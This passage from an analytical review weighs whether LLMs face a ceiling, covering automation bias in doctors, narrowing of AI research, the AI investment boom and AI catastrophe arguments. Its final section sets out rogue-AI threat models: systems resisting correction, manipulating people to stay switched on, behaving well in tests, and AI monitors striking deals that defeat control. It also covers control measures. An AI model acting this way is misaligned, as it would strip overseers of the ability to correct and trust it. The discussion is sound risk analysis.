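Doctors at work may also be less suggestible than doctors in experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of a chatbot in real clinics. The researchers tried to tell from doctors' notes whether the chatbot had assisted with the consultation, and did hardly better than chance. This is good evidence that the doctors weren't copying its assessments, though we would expect the same result if they had paid it little attention.

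People also adjust their trust when they get information about a system's reliability. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with deliberate errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three LLMs of different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with an interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The method looks promising, but other LLMs can probably spot errors inserted by a researcher more easily than errors LLMs make naturally. Kim and colleagues found that different models often make the same mistakes, and the light might stay green when they do.

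People also seem to become less enthusiastic about AI tools as they gain experience with them. In Stack Overflow's surveys of programmers, which *IACDM* (2026) cites, favourable views of the tools fell from over 70 per cent in 2024 to 60 per cent in 2025, while the share using them rose to 84 per cent. Only 3 per cent reported high trust in the tools' accuracy. But people who say they distrust a tool can still accept its output when they are tired.

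Checking everything takes a lot of time. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming with AI, reports data from the software company Faros on 22,000 developers. Individual output rose, but the time spent reviewing code, the bugs per developer and the incidents per change all grew several times faster. Faros sells tools for measuring such things, and the figures don't prove that AI caused the trend. But they suggest that the extra checking falls on different people from those who gain speed, and a reviewer with twice as much to read will probably read it less carefully.

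### Does misplaced trust require a ceiling?

People trust a system too much when they believe it is more reliable than it is, whether or not it has reached the limits of its design. This happened with the software that misread heart traces, and it can happen with a system that improves every month if its reputation improves faster.

A ceiling would affect how long people trust these systems more than they should. If errors keep getting rarer without limit, people will eventually be justified in trusting the systems without checking, as they are with pocket calculators, and the danger will last only until then. If the error rate stops falling while it is still too high for a job, users would keep seeing correct answers and checking less, but the system would never become reliable enough to use unchecked for that job.

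A ceiling could instead reduce misplaced trust, because people learn the faults of a stable tool. Developers now replace LLMs every few months, so a user who has learned where one model fails must start again with the next. If progress stopped, users would have time to find out what the systems can't do, and professions could write that knowledge into their training and rules.

How much users learn about a tool's reliability depends on how often they see it make a mistake. If the tool is wrong one time in twenty, a user who checks five answers a week will find an error about once a month and soon learn to be careful. If it is wrong one time in a thousand, the same user will wait almost four years on average for the first error. Ten thousand such users would find about 50 errors a week between them, so a regulator or hospital network that collected their reports could detect a floor in the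 error rate that no individual user would notice.

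## What is lost if research and money go to an approach that stalls?

Limited AI systems do harm when people rely on them too much, but LLMs may also do harm that users never notice, by taking researchers, chips and money that could have gone into something else. If LLMs stall, few people may have worked on the alternatives, and investors may own data centres that nobody needs. Studies have found some narrowing of AI research, though less than critics often suggest. The financial risk is easier to see, but investors could lose their money even if LLMs never reach a ceiling.

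### Why researchers crowd into one method

A technology that gets ahead can stay ahead for reasons that have little to do with its merits. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) gives the example of nuclear power, where early military demand favoured a reactor design that was less suitable for civilian use. Success attracts money, skills and compatible tools, which make the leading technology more attractive still. Neural networks were once held back in this way. Many of the key ideas date from the 1950s and 1980s, but researchers could not use them on a large scale until the 2010s, when they had enough data and found that graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video games, suited the method. Companies then built datasets and computers specifically for neural networks.

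Researchers also have personal reasons to work on the most popular approach. Someone who keeps working on a neglected method gives up citations and job offers now, while most of the benefit goes to whoever builds on the method if it turns out to be needed in 20 years. The field can therefore explore too few ideas even if each researcher chooses sensibly.

*Hype, Sustainability, and the Price of the Bigger-is-Better Paradigm in AI* (Varoquaux, Luccioni and Whittaker, 2024) describes how most university laboratories come to depend on companies for computing power. Reviewers ask for large experiments, and good scientific practice requires running them many times, which these laboratories can't afford. The number of parameters in large models was doubling every five months, while the price of computer memory had hardly changed for a decade. The paper cites an estimate that reducing the error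 rate to 5 per cent on ImageNet, a well-known test of image recognition, would take 567 times more computation.

They also argue that many useful applications don't need large models. On six kinds of task, including finding organs in medical scans and detecting objects in photographs, performance levelled off as models grew. In a study of epilepsy patients, logistic regression, a simple statistical method, predicted seizures after treatment as well as deep learning did. On the tables of data that businesses keep, methods based on decision trees made better predictions than neural networks and ran much faster.

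These examples are good evidence against using an LLM for everything, but they don't by themselves show that anything has been lost. If a small model works well for epilepsy, a hospital can use it today, however much OpenAI spends on a large one. Something is lost when the person who would have improved the small model works on LLMs instead. The flattening curves are also weaker evidence than they look, because scores on a test with a maximum have to flatten eventually, and most of the progress from reasoning models came after the paper.

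AAAI (2025), a report on the future of AI research, has a chapter on the diversity of research approaches. The report notes that more and more AI researchers work in companies, where hardware is easier to get. Its chapter on reasoning describes formal methods, whose conclusions are guaranteed to follow from their premises, as much less fashionable than generative AI, although engineers still rely on them to check chip designs and the safety of communications protocols.

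The survey in the same report suggests that the fashion in research doesn't match what many members believe is needed. Among members who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8 per cent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and symbols. This fits the doubts about scaling alone that most respondents expressed. However, members chose which topics to answer questions on, so enthusiasts for symbolic methods may have been overrepresented.

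The computer scientist David Jensen, lead author of a white paper that the Computing Community Consortium (2025) discussed with a panel, argues that each advance in AI came from people patiently exploring ideas outside the dominant paradigm. The panel wanted universities and government programmes to lead such work. Neural networks were once such an idea, which partly supports Jensen's claim. But many other unfashionable ideas led nowhere, and nobody can tell in advance which will succeed, so there is a case for funding several of them modestly.

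### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues tested the claim on 1.84 million papers posted to an online archive by August 2020. They picked out the papers on AI, used a statistical program to group the words in the abstracts into topics, and kept 557 of those topics. They measured how evenly the papers were spread over the topics and how different the topics were from one another. On most of their measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stopped rising in 2017, though the number of papers kept growing fast. Some of their checks with other methods showed a decline.

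Companies took part in AI research about ten times as often as in other fields, and samples of papers with company authors covered a narrower range of topics than samples without. Companies concentrated on subjects such as advertising, recommendation systems and hardware for deep learning, while universities did relatively more work on health and ethics. The difference in range was less clear when the researchers compared 188 organisations and allowed for how much each published. In that comparison, companies were narrower by a statistically significant margin in only five of 18 versions of the test. MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft.

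All of that happened before ChatGPT. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) cover more recent years in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*. They assigned keywords to 80,814 papers accepted by five leading AI conferences between 2017 and 2025, then counted the papers whose keywords included "language model".

| Year | All papers | Language-model papers | Other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
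| 2022 | 8,733 | fewer than 340 | more than 8,393 |
| 2023 | 12,121 | 944 | 11,177 |
| 2025 | 19,800 | 3,720 | 16,080 |

The share of papers on language models rose from less than 4 per cent to almost 19 per cent in three years, while the number of papers on everything else nearly doubled. The real share is probably higher, because the keywords miss some papers that use LLMs without mentioning them prominently, but it would have to be far higher for the rest of the field to have shrunk. Counting papers may still hide a problem, because a paper that needed thousands of chips counts the same as one that needed a laptop. Researchers can publish many papers on an alternative to language models without ever testing it at large scale.

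Research on some subjects did shrink. *How Does Research Evolve?* (2026) compares the number of papers on each topic in 2022–2024 with the number in 2019–2021. The five topics that declined most were all in machine learning: classical inference, the theory of fairness, graph learning, the training of deep networks, and offline reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from recorded experience. Deep networks are the basis of LLMs, so not every topic on the list is a rival that LLMs displaced. The decline of graph learning may also depend on which papers one counts, because Khanbayov and Kurban found that the number of papers on graph neural networks kept rising steadily at the conferences they studied.

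The clearest evidence of narrowing covers the whole of computer science. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) analysed 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025, comparing the vocabularies of pairs of papers from each year. In mathematics and physics, the average difference barely changed. In computer science, papers grew more alike at an almost constant rate throughout the decade, as more of them dealt with deep learning and generative AI. Biomedical papers also seemed to converge after 2022, but much of that convergence disappeared when Bekkerman and colleagues removed 105 standard phrases about licences and authors' contributions.

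The trend in computer science began well before ChatGPT, so LLMs did not start it, and it may have slowed slightly since 2021. AI researchers may have settled on fewer ideas, or AI may have become a larger part of computer science, which would make two randomly chosen papers more alike even if AI research were as varied as ever. The measure doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and only a narrowing of ideas within AI would leave the field without alternatives if LLMs stalled.

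### Narrower science, or wider?

A related worry is that AI makes scientists in other field study the same things. The largest study of this question, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, Nature, 2026), examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, excluding computer science and mathematics. The researchers trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI, and it identified 310,957. They used another program to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They then took separate samples of papers that used AI and papers that didn't, and measured the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper.

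By this measure, AI papers covered a 4.63 per cent smaller range of topics. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22 per cent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that scientists were focusing on popular results without building on one another's work. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others and received nearly five times as many citations, so a scientist has good reason to adopt AI even if the field becomes narrower. Hao and colleagues think that AI draws scientists towards questions that already have a lot of data.

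The figure of 4.63 per cent compares papers that use AI with papers that don't. It does not mean that the range of science as a whole shrank by that amount. AI papers made up only 0.75 per cent of the total, so their narrower range could hardly have affected the whole yet. Most of them used older kinds of machine learning. Hao and colleagues also accept that they can't prove that AI caused the difference. Scientists may use AI more in fields that were already concentrated.

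In at least one case, AI seems to have widened research. AlphaFold gave biologists predicted structures for many proteins whose structures nobody had determined in the laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. They have so far found no such shift in early drug development. AlphaFold supplied data where there had been none, which may explain why it drew biologists towards neglected proteins, whereas most AI tools seem to draw scientists towards well-studied questions.

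### LeCun's advice and LeCun's company

At a technology conference in Paris in May 2024, LeCun advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on LLMs, because large companies controlled that work and students had nothing to add. He was then a senior scientist at one of those companies. His advice supports the complaint about diverted research in one respect, since it implies that universities can no longer contribute much to the leading approach. David Danks, a philosopher who studies AI, also said at a Computing Community Consortium event that the best advances came from companies with computing resources that universities lacked.

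LeCun's next move counts partly against this. After leaving Meta he started AMI Labs, which builds "world models", systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change. It raised about $1 billion in March 2026, so investors will evidently fund a rival to LLMs. Research interest may be growing too. Khanbayov and Kurban looked for signs that a research topic is about to surge in popularity, and world models were among the topics that showed them in 2025. Their method is a rough guide. In an earlier test, only 27 per cent of the topics it picked out did surge, though that is about twice the share expected by chance.

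A billion dollars is a large sum for a research company, but four technology firms planned to spend about $725 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, or a billion every 12 hours. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of that equipment will serve customers, and researchers can make a lot of progress on a new idea with a small part of such a budget. More importantly, LeCun is one of the most famous people in AI, so his success in raising money is weak evidence that an unknown researcher with an equally good idea could do the same. His kind of world model also uses deep learning, so it would not help if deep learning as a whole had a ceiling.

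### The bitter lesson

The best-known defence of concentrating on scale is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers keep trying to build human knowledge into their programs, but that general methods that can use more computation work better in the long run. In chess, massive search beat programs based on experts' understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that contained knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. The lesson is bitter because building in knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researchers who do it, but later gets in the way.

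On this view, researchers who left hand-built methods for neural networks were responding sensibly to evidence, and paying people to keep working on every old idea would be wasteful. Sutton expected computation to keep getting cheaper. Varoquaux and colleagues reply that AI has mostly grown because companies spend more and more on it, and spending can't grow for ever. This is a fair correction to his explanation, but the methods he favoured still won.

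The bitter lesson supports LLMs less than people often assume, because it favours any general method that can use more computation. Sutton himself doubts that LLMs are the right one. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that they learn to imitate people and don't learn from the consequences of their own actions in the world. He suggested that LLMs, which rely heavily on human knowledge, might be overtaken by systems that learn from experience, and so become another example of the bitter lesson. Developers have moved some way in his direction by rewarding models for correct proofs and working programs. But this is still far from what Sutton has in mind, because a model generally stops learning in this way when its developer releases it.

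If LLMs stall, much of the investment could still serve another method. GPUs are good at multiplying large tables of numbers, which almost every neural network requires, and LeCun's world models can run on the same chips and software as ChatGPT. Power lines and buildings will outlast the chips. Methods based on logic would benefit less, because they spend much of their time exploring branching possibilities, which GPUs do less well. The hardware therefore favors successors that resemble today's systems, which is the pattern Klinger and colleagues feared.

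LLMs can also help researchers develop the approach that replaces LLMs. A small team with an unusual idea can now use an LLM to write code, run experiments and search the literature, work that once required several assistants. Nobody has measured how much this helps research on rival approaches. Safety research on LLMs may be harder to reuse if the successor works very differently.

### Paying for $725 billion of equipment

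The four firms behind the $725 billion are Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Tom's Hardware, citing figures compiled by the Financial Times, reported that the total was 77 per cent more than they spent in 2025. By a rough calculation, the equipment would have to bring in about $333 billion in revenue every year for six years. This assumes that it lasts six years on average, that investors want a return of 10 per cent a year, and that half of all revenue is left after running costs such as electricity and staff. If the firms bought the same amount each year, the revenue they needed would rise to about $2 trillion a year.

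This figure overstates what AI has to earn, because part of the money goes to ordinary cloud computing and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. Shorter-lived chips or lower margins would raise the figure.

Revenue is growing fast. OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning its recent revenue scaled up to a full year, passed $20 billion in 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026 that it was close to $70 billion. Reuters put Anthropic's above $65 billion at the end of July. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. At those rates, the two companies together would take in about $135 billion a year, which would have to double almost four times to reach $2 trillion. Other companies also earn money from AI, but adding all of the cloud firms' AI revenue to the total would double-count what OpenAI and Anthropic pay them for computing.

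Marcus worried about this gap in an August 2023 essay that asked whether generative AI would turn out to be a dud. He pointed out that investors seemed to expect a market of trillions of dollars a year, while actual revenue was rumoured to be in the hundreds of millions. Revenue has since grown more than a hundredfold, so it would be hard to argue now that too few people will pay for LLMs. But spending has also grown enormously, so his doubt about whether they will pay enough is still reasonable.

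At a Financial Times conference in November 2025, LeCun said that LLMs had enough uses to justify much of the investment in computing, but that the belief that they would reach human-level intelligence was a bubble. If he is right, the investors most at risk are those who paid prices that only make sense if LLMs reach that level.

### How a fall would spread

If AI stalls, the most direct losses would come through falling share prices. In October 2025 the Bank of England warned that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased and that shares in AI-focused technology companies looked particularly expensive. Five companies made up nearly 30 per cent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, which was more concentrated than at any time in 50 years. Anyone with an ordinary pension fund is therefore likely to have money in the AI boom without having chosen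 to. Gita Gopinath, a former deputy head of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that month that a crash as large as the dot-com crash of 2000 would cost American households more than $20 trillion. People who feel poorer spend less, so businesses with no connection to AI would lose customers.

Debt could make a fall worse. A company might borrow to build a data centre because an AI developer has agreed to rent it. If the developer can't pay, the company may default, and the lender is left with chips that lose value whenever a better generation appears. Suppliers also invest in their customers. In September 2025, the chip-maker Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, a major user of its chips. Such arrangements let the industry grow faster, but they also mean that one company's financial trouble quickly spreads to others.

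Officials disagreed about how much damage a bust would do. In October 2025 the IMF's chief economist, Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas, compared the boom with the dot-com years but thought a bust was unlikely to cause a financial crisis, because companies were paying for most of the investment from their own cash. Shareholders would lose money, but banks would mostly be safe. Two months later the Bank of England cited industry estimates that spending on AI infrastructure could exceed $5 trillion over five years, and that about half of it would be financed from outside the firms, mostly with debt. If that happens, Gourinchas's argument will become weaker each year the boom lasts. In January 2026 the IMF estimated that even a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would reduce global growth by 0.4 percentage points. That would be painful, but much milder than the 2008 crisis.

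### A ceiling without a crash, and a crash without a ceiling

Investors can lose money on a technology that keeps improving, so a fall in AI shares would not prove that the sceptics were right about the technology. In the late 1990s telecommunications companies laid far more optical fibre than anyone needed, and many of them went bankrupt. Internet traffic kept growing, and other companies later used the fibre. The same could happen with AI if several developers offered equally good models and competition pushed prices down to little more than the cost of running them. Users would get most of the benefit, and the investors who paid for the training would get very little.

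LLMs could reach a ceiling and still be profitable. A model that never improved again could still write routine software and translate documents for decades. Its developer could save a great deal of money by ending ever larger training runs, although competitors would have time to catch up. The value of the business would depend partly on the kind of ceiling. If the error rate could never fall below a certain level, LLMs would be excluded from work where mistakes are dangerous and hard to detect, but sales of coding tools would suffer less because programmers can test the code. Share prices might still fall sharply, because many investors have paid for growth that would no longer come.

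A crash might even look like a ceiling, since the OECD lists a fall in investment as a possible cause of a stall. Rival approaches could suffer too, because investors who had lost money on LLMs might be just as suspicious of world models. Something similar happened in the late 1980s, when companies lost faith in expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, because they were expensive to maintain and failed in situations their makers hadn't foreseen. Funders then tended to favour specific applications over general approaches to AI. For years afterwards, many machine learning researchers avoided the phrase "artificial intelligence", although their methods were quite different from those of expert systems.

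But a crash would also leave many chips for sale at low prices. A university group used a few gaming GPUs to train AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and it beat models trained on tens of thousands of ordinary processors. Cheap hardware let a small team test an idea that most of the field had neglected, and a glut of used AI chips could let others test another neglected idea.

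## Do the limitations make a catastrophe less likely?

A ceiling on AI's abilities could make a catastrophe less likely. Many people fear above all that AI will escape human control and kill everyone, and a system that can't plan far ahead or cope with surprises seems unlikely to do that. This reasoning is sound, but it applies to only some routes to catastrophe, and it is no stronger than the argument that the ceiling exists.

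### The argument from limitations

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The worst outcomes require AI with general abilities above a certain level.
2. The current approach to AI cannot reach that level.
3. The worst outcomes are therefore unlikely for as long as this approach dominates.

LeCun is its best-known defender. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that fears of AI threatening human existence were "complete B.S." He compared LLMs unfavourably with a cat, which has a mental model of the physical world, a lasting memory, and some capacity to reason and plan. But a ceiling on LLMs is only part of his case. He expects other methods to produce machines more intelligent than people, and he told the BBC in 2023 that engineers would make them safe, as they did with jet engines. He also denies that intelligence brings a wish to dominate.

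The argument is most convincing when it considers specific abilities rather than intelligence in general. To take control from people, a system would have to pursue a goal its operators don't share, plan for weeks or months, obtain money or computers, hide what it was doing and recover from setbacks. Without any one of these abilities it would probably fail, however good it was at mathematics, so a ceiling that ruled out just one could protect people. But the skill required also depends on how well people guard against the system. For example, it would need little skill to obtain computers if its operators had already given it access to thousands.

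*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) uses "existential risk" mainly to mean the risk of human extinction, and treats accidents and misuse separately from rogue AI, which is AI that pursues its own goals. Warnings about rogue AI usually assume AGI or superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything), so the argument that AI's limitations make a catastrophe less likely applies only to rogue AI. Misuse doesn't require general intelligence. Researchers easily turned a system built to design medicines, which had no general intelligence, to designing thousands of possible chemical weapons.

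In the usual account of rogue AI, people fail to specify exactly what they want. Staying switched on and gathering resources help with almost any goal, so the system tries to do both. It then improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people, resists their attempts to correct it, and wins. A ceiling would stop the self-improvement, and without that the system would probably lose. But it would not make goals easier to specify, and even a fairly weak system might resist correction.

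A ceiling would also strengthen the objection that people could simply turn a dangerous AI off. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, raised it in 2016, when he asked whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues answer that a superintelligence could foresee this and manipulate people into leaving it on, but that answer works only if the system is a superintelligence. Schmidt has since come to see AI as an existential risk, mainly because of malicious use, which an off switch would not prevent if the attacker controlled it.

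### Ability, reliability and speed

In LeCun's version of the argument, LLMs lack the ability to carry out a campaign against humanity, however often they tried, because they cannot plan over long periods and have no dependable model of the world. If this is right, it would be the best protection, but recent evidence has weakened this version more than the others. Most of the gap in ARC-AGI-3 scores closed within six months, and METR's time horizons have reached at least 16 hours.

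In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues examined another example in the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. Google had claimed that a team of agents wrote an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. But the prompt was thousands of lines long, Google did not release the code, and the agents may have copied from the many student operating systems online. Kapoor and Narayanan listed these faults but still counted the experiment among the mounting evidence that agents can work on certain tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. Writing an operating system is not much like deceiving a government, but a sceptic can no longer assume that AI systems are generally unable to follow long plans.

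Another version of the argument is that a system that often makes mistakes should rarely complete a long hostile plan. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability lags behind accuracy, and small errors accumulate over a long task. A hostile plan is also harder than an ordinary task of the same length, because a mistake can expose it. If an agent fails to hide a theft, its operator will investigate rather than try again, as they would after a failed flight booking.

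Unreliability protects people only if they notice failed attempts and respond to them, so the amount of protection depends on how often they do. Suppose each attempt has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding and one chance in ten of alerting people, who then prevent all further attempts. However many attempts there are, the chance that one succeeds before people intervene is at most 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1), or about 1 per cent. If people notice only one attempt in 1,000, the limit rises to 50 per cent. Automation bias makes people less likely to notice failed attempts and to respond to them.

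In the version about speed, AI may become both capable and reliable, but people and organisations adopt new technology slowly, so society has time to notice dangers and adapt. This version doesn't need premise 2, because the limit is in the society that uses AI.

### How fast can AI spread?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who also worked on the reliability study, make the fullest case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable with electricity or the internet, which transformed society over decades. They distinguish three stages: inventing a method such as the LLM, building products with it, and adopting those products. They find limits on the speed of each stage.

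Safety is one limit on the adoption of newer AI methods. A review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. The software company Epic sold a more complex tool to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly detecting cases that doctors had already found.

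Habit also limits how quickly a new technology takes effect. Factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity, because their owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around it. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but workers used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, which also produced the *AI 2027* scenario, replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and argues that this happened largely without their hospitals' involvement. It also predicts that the most important adopters will be AI laboratories, governments and armed forces. A laboratory can use a new model in its own research without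 anyone's permission. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a serious gap in an argument about catastrophe.

The two sets of figures are compatible, because one measures how many people use AI and the other how much they use it. A doctor who consults a chatbot once a month counts as a user but has hardly changed how she works. The risk of losing control, however, depends more on how many accounts, machines and decisions people hand over to AI. A few reckless organisations could hand over a great deal while most stay cautious. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique on LessWrong, similarly objects that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first even if AI is unlike earlier technologies.

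Narayanan and Kapoor have since narrowed their claims about what slow adoption shows. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from May 2026, they explain that slow adoption supports their view of jobs, but that their view of misuse rests on other grounds. An attacker can do harm without waiting for any organisation to change its habits, so the risk of misuse depends on whether a new ability helps attackers more than defenders.

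They also think the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero, a program by DeepMind, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself, but driverless cars took more than two decades because a mistake on a real road can kill someone. The AI Futures Project replies that the delay reflects how much data today's AI needs, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. LeCun makes the same comparison with teenagers to show what AI lacks. The AI Futures Project treats this limitation as temporary, but has no direct evidence of when AI will overcome it. Faster learning also wouldn't remove every delay. A better learner might need fewer drug trials, but a trial that measures survival after five years would still take five years.

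### Intelligence, power and control

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. Their case for safety rests on the difference between intelligence and power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but far more power, because they have better tools and more knowledge. AI is one of those tools, so they doubt that AI alone will be meaningfully more capable than people who work with AI, except in a few tasks such as chess where speed is decisive.

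They predict, for instance, that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Chance decides much of what happens in these areas, and they think human performance is already close to the limit. Like Majumdar's, this ceiling comes from the unpredictability of the world and would apply to any kind of AI.

The AI Futures Project accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason why they should lie at the human level. In 1980 professional pundits might have seemed as good as forecasters could get, but the psychologist Philip Tetlock later identified "superforecasters" who did better, and teams with simple software did better still. One reader of the post objected that gains of this kind tend to shrink, as they do in athletics. The history shows that people have placed the limit too low before, but not how far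 it lies above current human performance. The question of persuasion will be hard to settle by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor discount tests in which people lose little by being persuaded, such as those that ask them to donate a £20 bonus to charity, so an AI that raised more money than human canvassers would not by itself refute them.

If people with AI can match any AI, they have many ways to control it. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a person can usefully approve every action, since the approval soon becomes a formality. They prefer methods from other branches of engineering:

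- audits before and during use, and monitoring that calls in a person when something unusual happens;
- circuit breakers that stop a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold;
- access to only the files and machines that a task requires;
- designs that let people reverse an action;
- simpler, more dependable AI that oversees more capable AI.

The AI Futures Project agrees that these methods are valuable, and even that they might work indefinitely if AI remained limited and showed little independent purpose. This concession means that a sufficiently low ceiling would settle much of the dispute in Narayanan and Kapoor's favour. But the AI Futures Project doesn't expect AI to stay that limited. It compares using ordinary security measures against a superintelligence to using a good password against the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and would rather make sure the AI doesn't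 want to attack.

Much depends on whether people can trust the AI that helps them. If they need one AI to find faults in another, they get the full benefit of its abilities only if it is honest and has different blind spots from the AI it checks. The AI Futures Project describes a scenario in which American and Chinese AI systems, each meant to defend against the other, make a deal with each other. No one has shown that such a deal is likely, but it would defeat the plan of using AI to control AI.

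Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to notice dangerous systems early. They argue that a robot that ignored traffic laws because someone had asked it to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible would never be given important work. They regard deception by AI as an engineering problem, and note that developers can examine a system's internals. In reply, the AI Futures Project points to Grok, xAI's chatbot, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update that xAI had evidently not tested enough, and which millions of people went on using. That is good evidence that companies skip tests, but a chatbot that insults people is much easier to notice than one that behaves well until it has power.

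### Risks that may be zero

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which AI acts against its developers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Better measurements later resolved that uncertainty. They contrast such risks with nuclear war, where the uncertainty comes mostly from how events will unfold.

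The AI Futures Project considers the distinction incoherent, since unknown facts, such as a leader's plans, could also settle whether there will be a nuclear war. Forecasters on the website Metaculus also disagree about the chance of a nuclear war before 2050, with a quarter putting it below 16 per cent and another quarter above 40. The AI Futures Project adds that in early 2020 some people dismissed a COVID-19 pandemic as speculative. The distinction seems useful for deciding what to study, but a poor reason to put off precautions, since a 2 per cent chance of an impact deserved attention even though it later turned out to be zero.

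Narayanan and Kapoor do want precautions. They favour resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and better computer security for schools, hospitals and power grids. They oppose nonproliferation, which would restrict powerful AI to a few organisations. In their May 2026 essay they argue that it would gain only months, because freely available models are close behind the best ones. They admit that governments have been bad at resilience, which requires many agencies to cooperate.

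They also admit that spreading AI widely could make a superintelligence harder to contain. Someone who is sure that AI has a low ceiling can accept that risk, but anyone else has to weigh it against the danger of a few companies holding all the power. Narayanan and Kapoor think preparing now for a danger that may be decades away is as futile as planning for computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. The AI Futures Project replies that people regularly regret waiting, as with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

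The table sets out how their main claims would fare if AI kept improving without limit.

| Claim | Without a ceiling |
|---|---|
| Organisations adopt AI slowly | Holds for cautious organisations, less well for AI laboratories and not for attackers |
| Real-world trials limit learning | Holds in part, since better learners need fewer trials but not shorter ones |
| People can control AI with AI's help | Holds only while they can trust or check the helper |
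| Misaligned systems fail early tests | Fails if a system can recognise a test and behave well in it |
| Resilience limits the damage | Holds as long as defences keep pace with attacks |

The two sides disagree less about policy than about forecasts. In November 2025 they published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). According to an AI-generated abstract, the essay concludes that alignment remains unsolved and that AI should not control critical systems on its own. If the abstract is accurate, even the sceptics would not rely on AI's limitations to keep people safe.

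### Does fear of extinction draw attention from present harms?

Critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru say that talk of extinction diverts people from harms that AI already does, including biased decisions, misinformation and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Distraction Argument and reconstruct it in steps:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that may never exist.
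2. If it has these effects, it distracts from present harms.
3. It therefore distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each claimed effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Funding for generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this better than fear does. Executives are prominent in AI policy, but they were also prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Companies still respond to present harms, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, though they allow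 that some distraction is possible.

Their examples show that politicians and companies still dealt with present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. The examples also end in 2024. One of the lead authors, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so a reader might want independent evidence.

The AI Futures Project, which is also not neutral, notes that Microsoft alone reported over 400 people working on responsible AI, which covers subjects such as bias and privacy. The project roughly estimates that all the world's companies together employed about 125 researchers on alignment and extinction. Even if the real number were three times as high, it would be hard to argue that most of the researchers were working on extinction.

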